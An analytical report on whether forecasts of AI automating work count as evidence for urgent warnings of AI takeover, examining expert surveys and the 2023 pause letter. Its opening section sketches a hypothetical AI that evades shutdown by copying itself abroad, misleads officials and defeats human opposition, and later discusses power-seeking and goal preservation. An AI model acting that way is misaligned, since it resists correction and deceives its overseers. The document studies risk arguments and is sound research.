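# Automation forecasts as evidence of urgency in warnings of AI takeover

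## What automation forecasts date and what takeover warnings describe

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will, whether or not humanity survives. Researchers, company executives and campaigners have warned of a takeover for years, and many of them say how soon it could come. They often take the date from a forecast of something else, such as the year when AI will be able to do most paid work or the work of AI researchers. Forecasters call such an estimate a timeline and usually give it as a median year, the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

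Whether a forecast of automation also indicates when takeover could become a danger depends on how AI that can automate jobs would lead to AI that can take over. Some people who warn of takeover defend a view about this. Others use one term for both kinds of AI, most often "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so readers may not notice that the argument has moved from jobs to catastrophe.

### Three kinds of AI

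Labour-automating AI is AI that can do most or all paid work, or all work done at a computer, at least as well as people. At an insurance company, for example, AI systems could settle claims, draft contracts, answer phones and keep the accounts, while a few human directors set the budget and could stop using the systems at any time.

Research-automating AI can do most or all of the work of developing better AI. In a laboratory using it, AI systems would propose the experiments, write the code, interpret the results and train the next model, while the remaining staff would mostly decide how much computing power to buy.

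A superhuman strategic actor is an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that pursues its own aims and can outplan and overcome organised human opposition. Suppose its operators decide to shut it down, but it has already copied itself to rented servers abroad, earned money and misled the officials who might have intervened. Governments and companies then join forces against it and lose. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote in his 2022 essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* that in such a defeat people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained."

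Takeover warnings are mostly about the strategic actor. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public debates about AI risk, breaks the speakers' reasoning into chains of steps. Paid work plays no part in two of the patterns it describes. In the first, which covers fourteen chains from twelve speakers, a superintelligence (roughly, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) eliminates humanity. AI becomes vastly more capable, has goals at odds with human welfare, seeks self-preservation and resources as means to those goals, and pushes humanity aside. In the second, which covers six chains from four speakers, people cannot control AI or bargain with it because it is far more intelligent and can predict and exploit them.

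A system could belong to one of these kinds and not to another. The insurance company's AI might do every job in the building and have no aim that lasts beyond its current task. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, similarly note that a system could qualify as AGI on an economic definition and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. An AI that ran a whole AI laboratory might be very bad at nursing or plumbing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists fully autonomous AI research among three capabilities that deserve separate attention, and remarks that a system can threaten national security even if it doesn't count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive cars. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020)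 goes further and argues that AI could endanger humanity's existence without reaching human level at everything. An AI that excelled at hacking, persuasion and planning could be a strategic actor even if it could not work as a dentist.

### What "AGI" stands for, and when it has arrived

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This closely matches labour-automating AI, since a system meets the definition by doing jobs better than people do. The phrase "highly autonomous" adds that the system needs little supervision, which does not mean that it has aims of its own.

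OpenAI has also explained the same mission with a different phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," which does not mention work. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission without a definition and writes separately about who will control superintelligence.

The wider literature is no more consistent about what AGI means. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. One is close to the Charter's, another is based on automating AI research, and a third on a system's capacity to form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the method. "AGI" can therefore mean AI that automates labour, AI that automates research, or something partway to a strategic actor. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also criticises writers for using "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. In *Definitional alignment before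 capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) shows that whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. He took the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

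A forecast also needs to say what counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability existence:** the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** the point at which companies have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working.
- **Societal transformation:** the point at which AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics.

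The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gaps can also be short. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

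The stage also matters for takeover. A takeover that begins with an AI escaping from a laboratory requires only that the AI exist, but one that happens because companies and armies have handed their operations to an AI requires deployment first. The date on which the capability first exists is too early for the second scenario.

### One argument, read two ways

Stripped to its bones, the argument at issue runs like this:

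1. AGI is likely within five years.
2. AGI could overpower humanity.
3. So within five years humanity may face AI that could overpower it.

Call the first line the date premise and the second the danger premise.

If "AGI" means labour-automating AI throughout the argument, the date premise has some evidence behind it. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years, although the median in a large survey of researchers, which used its own definition, was 2047. A reader may doubt the early dates, but they are for the kind of AI the premise refers to. The danger premise, however, lacks support under this definition. Doing most jobs well does not give an AI an aim beyond the job. Nor does it show that systems working for rival companies would combine, or that they would win if governments fought back.

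The size of this gap depends on whether AI can do all work or only most of it. If AI did all work at least as well as people, that would include the work of generals, intelligence officers and political strategists. It would then already have much of the ability to overpower humanity, and would mainly lack aims that would lead it to do so. AI that did only most work might lack those skills, and the Charter's wording leaves open whether they are included.

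If "AGI" means a superhuman strategic actor throughout the argument, the danger premise becomes nearly true by definition, but automation forecasts no longer support the date premise. Someone who forecasts that AI will do most office work by 2031 has not said when AI could defeat a coalition of states. The same forecaster might give a much later year for that, or say it will never happen.

Philosophers call this fault equivocation, which means using one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion only seems to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives a stock example, an argument that death is happiness because each is "the end of life". "End" means stopping in one premise and purpose in the other.

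Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, gives a slightly different account, which treats equivocation as a failure of evidence and fits AI warnings better. He considers the argument that bats are mammals and bats have handles, so some mammals have handles. If "bat" has one meaning throughout, the argument is valid, but nobody has reason to believe both premises on either meaning. The argument might even turn out to be sound for reasons its author never had. The way to answer a charge of equivocation is therefore to settle on one meaning and give reasons for both premises under it. Stoneham adds that a single sentence can equivocate, if the speaker means a word one way and the reasons support the sentence only when the word is read another way. His account can therefore apply to a warning that is only one sentence long.

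Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made the same charge against what they took to be the standard argument about AI risk. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argued that "intelligence" means general, human-like intelligence in the first premise but only skill at reaching given goals in the second. They then tried using each meaning in both premises. An AI with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, which casts doubt on the second premise. An AI with only goal-reaching skill might be like today's superhuman chess and Go programs, which have no knowledge of anything beyond the board, and this casts doubt on the first premise.

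Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gave the kind of answer that Stoneham recommends. He argued that both premises require only skill at reaching goals. A machine built to make paperclips can reflect on its goal, but it will judge any new goal by the number of paperclips that would result, and so will nearly always keep the old one. Müller and Cannon's objection has not clearly been refuted, since it depends partly on whether there are objective moral truths that a clever enough machine would discover and act on. But the dispute is now about how capable machines would treat their goals, which is a much better subject for debate than the meaning of a word.

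### What would repair the argument

The five-year argument needs a premise about whether, how and how soon AI that automates labour would lead to a superhuman strategic actor. Two such premises are common.

One possible link between automation and takeover is AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, in a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at such work could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". On this view, AI that can do most jobs will soon be able to do AI research, if it cannot already, and its successors will become far more capable than people.

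The argument from automation forecasts to urgency is weak where it assumes that takeover risk would follow soon after automation. Sarma and colleagues set out three positions on takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and vastly superhuman AI. Believers in a rapid takeoff expect AI research by AI to compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Believers in a gradual takeoff expect the change to take years and to have visible effects along the way. Others expect bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and true superintelligence. If they are right, a forecast of automation in five years would be weak evidence about takeover risk during those five years. Sarma and colleagues also note that handing more of the research to AI does not guarantee faster progress, because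 the extra automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

The other common premise relies on large numbers of AIs rather than superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) analyse the claim that AI will become extremely powerful and, if it does, will destroy humanity. One route to extreme power they describe is "supernumerosity", in which millions of human-level AIs run large parts of the economy and of the world's weapons systems, and humanity loses a strategic contest with them. Karnofsky similarly argues that a population of AIs about as large as humanity's, with human-like skills and the aim of disempowering people, would be "a civilization-level problem."

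On this route, AI that can do people's jobs is closer to being able to win a war, but only if it is in use on an enormous scale. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a self-described non-specialist replying to Karnofsky doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers arriving within about a year, or find useful work for them outside certain sectors. The reply still treats a takeover as plausible without such numbers.

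Neither route explains why AIs would turn on people. Karnofsky acknowledges this. His essay covers what AI could do if it were aimed at defeating humanity, and he leaves whether and why that would happen for later. Fully repairing the argument requires accounting for both the aim and the ability, and estimating how long both would take to appear.

### A test for dated warnings

The same four steps work for any warning that comes with a date.

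1. **Name what the date is for.** This means the kind of AI and, where the source allows, the stage: existence, deployment or transformation.
2. **Name what the speaker fears.** Words slip here too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) catches writers on both sides of the debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as existential, but leave out a future in which AI holds political control and people keep a good deal of personal freedom. If people had not agreed to that future and could not undo it, it would still be a takeover.
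3. **Look for a connecting premise,** and for any reasons the speaker gives for it.
4. **Write two fixed-referent readings.** A referent is the thing in the world that a word stands for in a given sentence, and in a fixed-referent reading the date and the danger concern the same kind of AI. One version keeps to the AI that the forecast dates, the other to the AI that the speaker fears.

The five-year argument can be read in two ways. On the first reading, AI able to do most paid work is likely within five years, and this same AI could overpower humanity. Anyone who asserts this needs to explain why AI with those abilities would be so dangerous. On the second reading, AI with its own aims and the power to defeat organised human opposition is likely within five years, and what needs support is the date.

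Four findings are possible. One is an *unstated change of referent*, where the speaker gives a date for one kind of AI and warns of danger from another without connecting them. Another is a *stated connection*, where the speaker says how one leads to the other. The reader may find this connection unconvincing but can argue with it.

The speaker may also use the same kind of AI in both the forecast and the warning. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out step by step, does this well. Its opening premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, and persuasion. The later steps are about whether those same systems would seek power in ways nobody intended. Google DeepMind's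 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does something similar. It uses "short timelines" to mean that AI matching the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks will arrive before 2030, and it cites earlier work that places many of the most severe risks at that same level. A sceptic can still ask whether that much skill is enough for a takeover, but because the forecast and the warning are about the same AI, the objection would be to the danger premise itself.

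Finally, a speaker may say how likely a takeover is, or how bad it would be, without saying when. In that case there is no timeline to misapply.

An unstated change of referent leaves a gap in an argument. It does not show that the conclusion is false, because a superhuman strategic actor could arrive within five years for reasons the speaker never mentioned. It is also not evidence of dishonesty. Stoneham points out that in subtle cases people do not see that a word has two readings until someone sets out the reasons for each claim side by side. A speaker may also have had a carefully worked-out view of how automation leads to takeover but no room for it in a short public letter.

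## Surveys of AI researchers: dates for automation, undated odds of extinction

Sarma and colleagues report 2047 as AI researchers' median forecast, a figure from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Respondents gave dates for the automation of work and, in separate questions, estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction. All but one of the extinction questions had no time frame.

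### Who answered, and what they dated

The full results are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025. They wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. About 18,500 email addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about AI's future, the researchers kept the invitation vague and offered $50 for taking part. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts and alarmists did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most of the dates came from people who had not studied the question closely.

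One group of 1,714 respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." A separate group of 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers." Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

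These definitions of labour-automating AI are demanding because the machines must do all work, and do it both better and more cheaply than people. Neither definition specifies whether the machines have aims of their own.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. For HLMI, the average curve reaches 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. For full automation of labour, it reaches 50% in 2116, compared with 2164. People often loosely call these years medians.

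### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

In all three surveys that asked about both HLMI and full automation of jobs, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the forecasts put full automation decades later. It should come no later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job as well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, describes the two questions as "logically similar" but gives an even chance of full automation only after 122 years.

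Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the survey differed for the two groups. Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may have made them less likely to say that machines will soon do everything. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two other explanations. Respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or they may have ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would adopt the machines.

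The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. When respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, the forecast reached 50% after 34 years. The 2047 figure combines the two.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual answers and found that opinion on full automation was sharply split. One large cluster of respondents thought it almost impossible by 2080 or 2100, and another thought it almost certain. The average date of 2116 is therefore a compromise that few of them held. Adamczewski's analysis pools the answers about HLMI and full automation and uses medians, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling is debatable, and Adamczewski is only moderately confident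 that it is an improvement. Adamczewski also found that other writers had reported the HLMI date far more often than the date for full automation. Warnings that cite only the HLMI date of 2047 leave out a much later answer to nearly the same question.

### The odds of extinction

Each respondent estimated the overall effect of HLMI on humanity, and many also answered one of three questions about extinction. All three described the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of the questions and most of the results.

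| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |
| HLMI, with an "extremely bad" effect such as extinction | none ("in the long run") | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |

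The only time limit on the odds of extinction is 2123, which is later than even the late date forecast for full automation. A respondent who feared a catastrophe in 2035 and another who feared one in 2120 could therefore have given the same answer.

The three extinction questions also do not specify how capable the AI would be, and two of them cover more than takeover. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, "future AI advances" would have caused human extinction without any AI gaining control. The question about human inability to control AI comes closest to takeover. Its median is twice the median for AI advances in general, although it covers only some of the ways AI advances could end in disaster. One person could not consistently think the narrower outcome more likely, but different people answered the two questions, and the wording may have influenced their answers,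 as it seems to have done with the dates for automation.

Of the four questions, only the one about HLMI's overall effect concerns the same AI whose arrival the respondents dated. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. By the test in the previous section, their answers are a danger estimate without a date. Grace and colleagues do not claim that extinction could come by 2047, so a reader who combines 2047 and 5% into one warning is making that connection themselves.

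Other questions put a date on something closer to takeover. Respondents considered eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. This is some evidence about when AI might seek power, but not about when it could succeed in gaining it. Respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The scenario in which powerful AI systems with the wrong goals push people out of decision-making ranked tenth for extreme concern. More than 30% still thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, but concern ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be.

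Researchers can ask directly for the odds of extinction by a given date, as Karger and colleagues did in a 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. Answers to dated questions can still be unreliable. Karger and colleagues also found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded.

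### How long from human-level machines to superintelligence

Estimating a date for takeover from a date for automation requires knowing what happens after machines match people at work. Two surveys included questions about this.

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the results of a questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They also used the term HLMI, but defined it as machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ..." The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of existing by 2040. They then asked how soon after HLMI there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions." The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

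Those figures depend heavily on who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and might be expected to favour early dates. The median conference-goer gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, and the median highly cited author gave 50%. The highly cited authors' median date for HLMI was 2050. Adding thirty years to that date puts an even chance of superintelligence at roughly 2080, forty years later than a reader might take from the survey as a whole.

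Sarma and colleagues mix up the two versions of HLMI in their RAND review. When discussing how wording affects surveys, they attach Müller and Bostrom's definition to the 69-year gap that Grace and colleagues found. This makes the gap look more reasonable than it is, since one would expect AI that does *most* professions as well as a typical person to arrive well before AI that does *all* of them better. Grace and colleagues actually compared every task with every occupation. The review's summary defines HLMI correctly, but it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, when Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, as the 2024 preprint suggests.

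AI Impacts asked 282 people a similar question in 2023. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. But AI Impacts counted machines as vastly better if they were "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper," so an AI no more skilled than good human professionals would qualify if it cost almost nothing to run. Both estimates therefore include some futures without superintelligence as this report uses the word.

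Respondents also disagreed about whether automated research would set off an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts asked them to judge the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly right, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely. Answers to another question suggest a slower change. The median estimates were a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up (for example, tenfold) within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty.

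Respondents' answers also complicate the expectation that AI research will be automated early and the rest of the economy will follow. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues. Researchers may be overrating how hard their own work is to replace. But if they are right, AI would do much of the world's other work before it could run the research that is supposed to produce superintelligence.

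These answers do not support treating 2047 as the date of superintelligence. If HLMI arrived that year, the median respondent would give only a 10% chance of vastly better machines by 2049. A 10% chance could still justify substantial preparation, especially if the consequences might be irreversible, but that case would rest on a small probability, not on what researchers expect. Neither survey included a question about when AI might have aims of its own and be able to defeat organised opposition.

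### Putting the date beside the danger

Müller and Bostrom end by writing that experts think superintelligence "likely to come in a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity", and that this is reason enough to study its possible impact before it is too late. For the claim about timing, they linked the two technologies by asking how long superintelligence would take to follow HLMI. They state no such link for the claim about danger, which relies on an average 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure comes from a question about the long-run effect of HLMI, though they report the results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence".

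If the conclusion referred only to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), it would be that experts give even odds of machines able to do most human professions by 2040 to 2050, and a 31% chance that such machines will turn out badly for humanity in the long run. The survey supports both claims but gives no date for the harm. If the conclusion referred only to superintelligence, it would be that experts expect it within about thirty years after HLMI and were not asked how dangerous it would be.

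Müller and Bostrom do not state that the referent of their danger claim has changed, but the change is mild. The respondents had just answered a question about superintelligence, so many of them probably had it in mind when they considered the long run. Müller and Bostrom also offer a more cautious argument that does not depend on the survey. They know of no compelling reason to think that AI progress will stop, or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity. This argument is enough to support their proposal, which is only for more research.

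AI Impacts' own summary of the 2023 survey, a list of six findings for a general audience, pairs the two more loosely. The first finding is that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades, and the third is that the median respondent put at least 5% on advanced AI leading to human extinction or something similar. AI Impacts does not say the two are related, but a reader could easily conclude that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction by the 2040s. A summary limited to HLMI would give an even chance that it will be feasible by 2047 and the median researcher's 5% chance that its long-run effect will be extremely bad, with no date for that outcome.

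The preprint's abstract also uses the wrong term. It says 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from "superhuman AI" were more likely than bad ones, but the question was about HLMI. The journal version corrects this.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of AI Impacts' summary objected, more basically, that forecasts of HLMI and full automation are weak evidence of how close we are to AI that could kill everyone, because such an AI might arrive before either milestone. This is a good reason not to treat 2047 as the earliest possible date for takeover. If the commenter is right, neither an early nor a late date for automation should much change how urgent we think the risk is.

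### A forecast from 2026

Much has changed in AI since October 2023. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put new questions to its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

The panel also defines AGI in terms of work. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The similarity of these dates to the 2023 forecast for HLMI is poor evidence that expectations have not changed, because the definitions differ. The panel's AGI need not do physical work and can cost more than people do, which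 makes it easier to reach than HLMI, but it must also be on sale, which makes it harder. A footnote in the same publication defines AGI differently, as a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The panel's dates are for the year in which most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a laboratory first builds it. The dates also assume that this agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Without the assumption, the even-odds year would be roughly in the late 2050s, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%).

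The panel also seems to underestimate near-term progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result for software tasks does not prove that the panel is wrong about all office work in 2050, but it is a reason to take earlier dates for automation seriously.

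The panel also rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The scale measures only the size of the change, so an AI takeover and an age of abundance under human control could both count towards the 11%.

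## The 2023 letter calling for a pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known open letter about AI, put a claim about existing systems and a question about losing control of civilisation in the same paragraph, whereas surveys ask about dates and dangers in separate questions. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In it, scientists, executives and campaigners asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March 2023 and had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but the laboratories did not pause.

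Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw it when the institute invited them to sign.

### From current systems to "nonhuman minds"

The letter opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity." It does not define "human-competitive", which could describe a program that matches people in exams, one that takes their jobs, or one that competes with humanity for control. The letter then refers to "Advanced AI", a phrase from an earlier set of principles. By the end of the first paragraph, it has moved from a general claim about a class of AI to a complaint about actual products,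 describing a race in recent months to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control.

The letter's second paragraph begins by stating that contemporary systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and so "we must ask ourselves" four questions.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" first asks whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, which the language models of 2023 could already write. It then asks whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". Doing that would require AI far more capable than GPT-4.

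The next question is whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". "Outnumber" and "outsmart" match the two routes to power described earlier in this report, huge populations of AIs and superintelligence. But "obsolete" and "replace" can apply to workers as well as to a species, and a reader who has just finished a sentence about jobs can take "replace us" to mean "at work". The last question, whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization", makes the replacement sound much more serious. The drafters move from labour-automating AI to something like a strategic actor between two adjacent questions, without remarking on the change.

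The letter's question about losing control does not specify a kind of AI. An AI could seize control, but people could also lose it gradually by relying on systems that nobody understands.

The letter does not say that AI able to do every job would develop aims of its own, or how long that might take. Its description of a race between companies comes closest to linking automation with takeover. If companies keep building more powerful systems that nobody can control, one of those systems might eventually be powerful enough to take over. That inference is reasonable, but the letter leaves readers to make it themselves and doesn't estimate how quickly this might happen.

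The letter is more careful about time than its reputation suggests. It uses "now" for what current systems can do and for when precautions should start. OpenAI had written that independent review and limits on computing power might be important "at some point", and the letter replies, "That point is now." It uses "eventually" for the minds that might replace humanity. Its four questions all begin with "Should we", so they are about what people ought to choose and do not predict a takeover.

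### What the notes support

For the "extensive research" behind the opening sentence, the drafters list twelve works in a note. These works are about very different systems.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated the share of tasks in American jobs that language models could speed up. They found that about 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. People could do about 15% of all tasks much faster at the same quality with a model alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built on such models. These figures concern models like GPT-4 used as tools. Eloundou and colleagues did not separate helping workers from replacing them, or predict timing. They also remarked that occupations in which AI tools could do nearly all the work would be rare.

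The 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is about the harms of building ever larger language models. In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Kahn (2023) quotes Bender's summary of those harms, which includes the concentration of power in human hands and damage to the information ecosystem. Bender added that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'"

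Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a theoretical argument for why a superintelligence might take control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, fears AI that has superhuman skill at tasks that confer power, makes plans in pursuit of objectives, and understands what it would gain from power over people. He gave a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070. In May 2022 he put the chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%.

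Carlsmith, one of the letter's sources, also discusses the step from automation to power-seeking AI, which the drafters leave out, and he treats it as uncertain. An automated economy might make little use of AI that plans strategically, he writes, because many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need it, and specialised systems may be enough for others. But he expects such planning to be useful for many tasks, and thinks that building planners may prove the most efficient way to automate some of them.

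Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). But no single meaning of "human-competitive intelligence" makes all of these works support the sentence. The research on language models is relevant if the phrase means models like GPT-4, but Bostrom's and Carlsmith's arguments are mostly about AI that could overpower people. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, co-author of another of the twelve works, told Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as nuclear war.

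This resembles the equivocation within a single sentence that Stoneham describes. The drafters could reply that they meant the phrase to cover both kinds of AI and "profound risks" to cover several kinds of harm. That would remove the equivocation, but evidence about chatbots and jobs would then not support the worry about nonhuman minds.

The drafters cite two works on GPT-4 to support their claim about present ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam but was rated below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests. OpenAI describes the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" and notes that it does not learn from experience. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued from a wide range of tests that GPT-4 could reasonably count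 as an early and incomplete AGI. By AGI they meant broad mental ability at or above the human level, which does not require an AI to have aims of its own. Russell later asked Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals and was acting on them, and Bubeck replied, "We have no idea," according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023).

The two works are reasonable evidence that GPT-4 was "becoming" competitive with people on some general tasks, but poor evidence of how close anyone was to building AI that could win a conflict with humanity.

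### The letter with one kind of AI throughout

If the letter concerned only the AI of March 2023, only some of its warnings would be plausible. On that reading, models such as GPT-4 are becoming as good as people at general tasks, and society must decide whether to let them spread propaganda, take all the jobs, replace humanity and take control of civilisation. These models could plausibly spread propaganda and take some jobs. The other warnings would require an account of how GPT-4 could overcome organised opposition, and at least one of the people the institute consulted did not believe it could. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio denied that the letter claimed GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, a claim he said "would be technically wrong". A pause in training larger models would also be a poor remedy for dangers from existing models,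 because it would leave them in use.

If the letter concerned only minds that could overpower people, its argument would be that such minds may exist eventually, and that society should decide whether to build them before a few companies make that decision. Bostrom and Carlsmith give reasons to take this seriously, but GPT-4's exam results would do little to show that the decision is urgent. An immediate pause would need another justification, such as that laws and safety methods take years to prepare, or that nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. The letter comes close to both arguments when it complains about the lack of planning and about "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Neither argument depends on a date for takeover, and either would have been a better focus for the letter than the comparison with human performance.

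Judging by its text alone, the letter shifts, without saying so, from systems that are competitive with people now to minds that might one day replace them. The fault is milder than in the five-year argument, because the letter gives no date for takeover and does not assert that it will happen.

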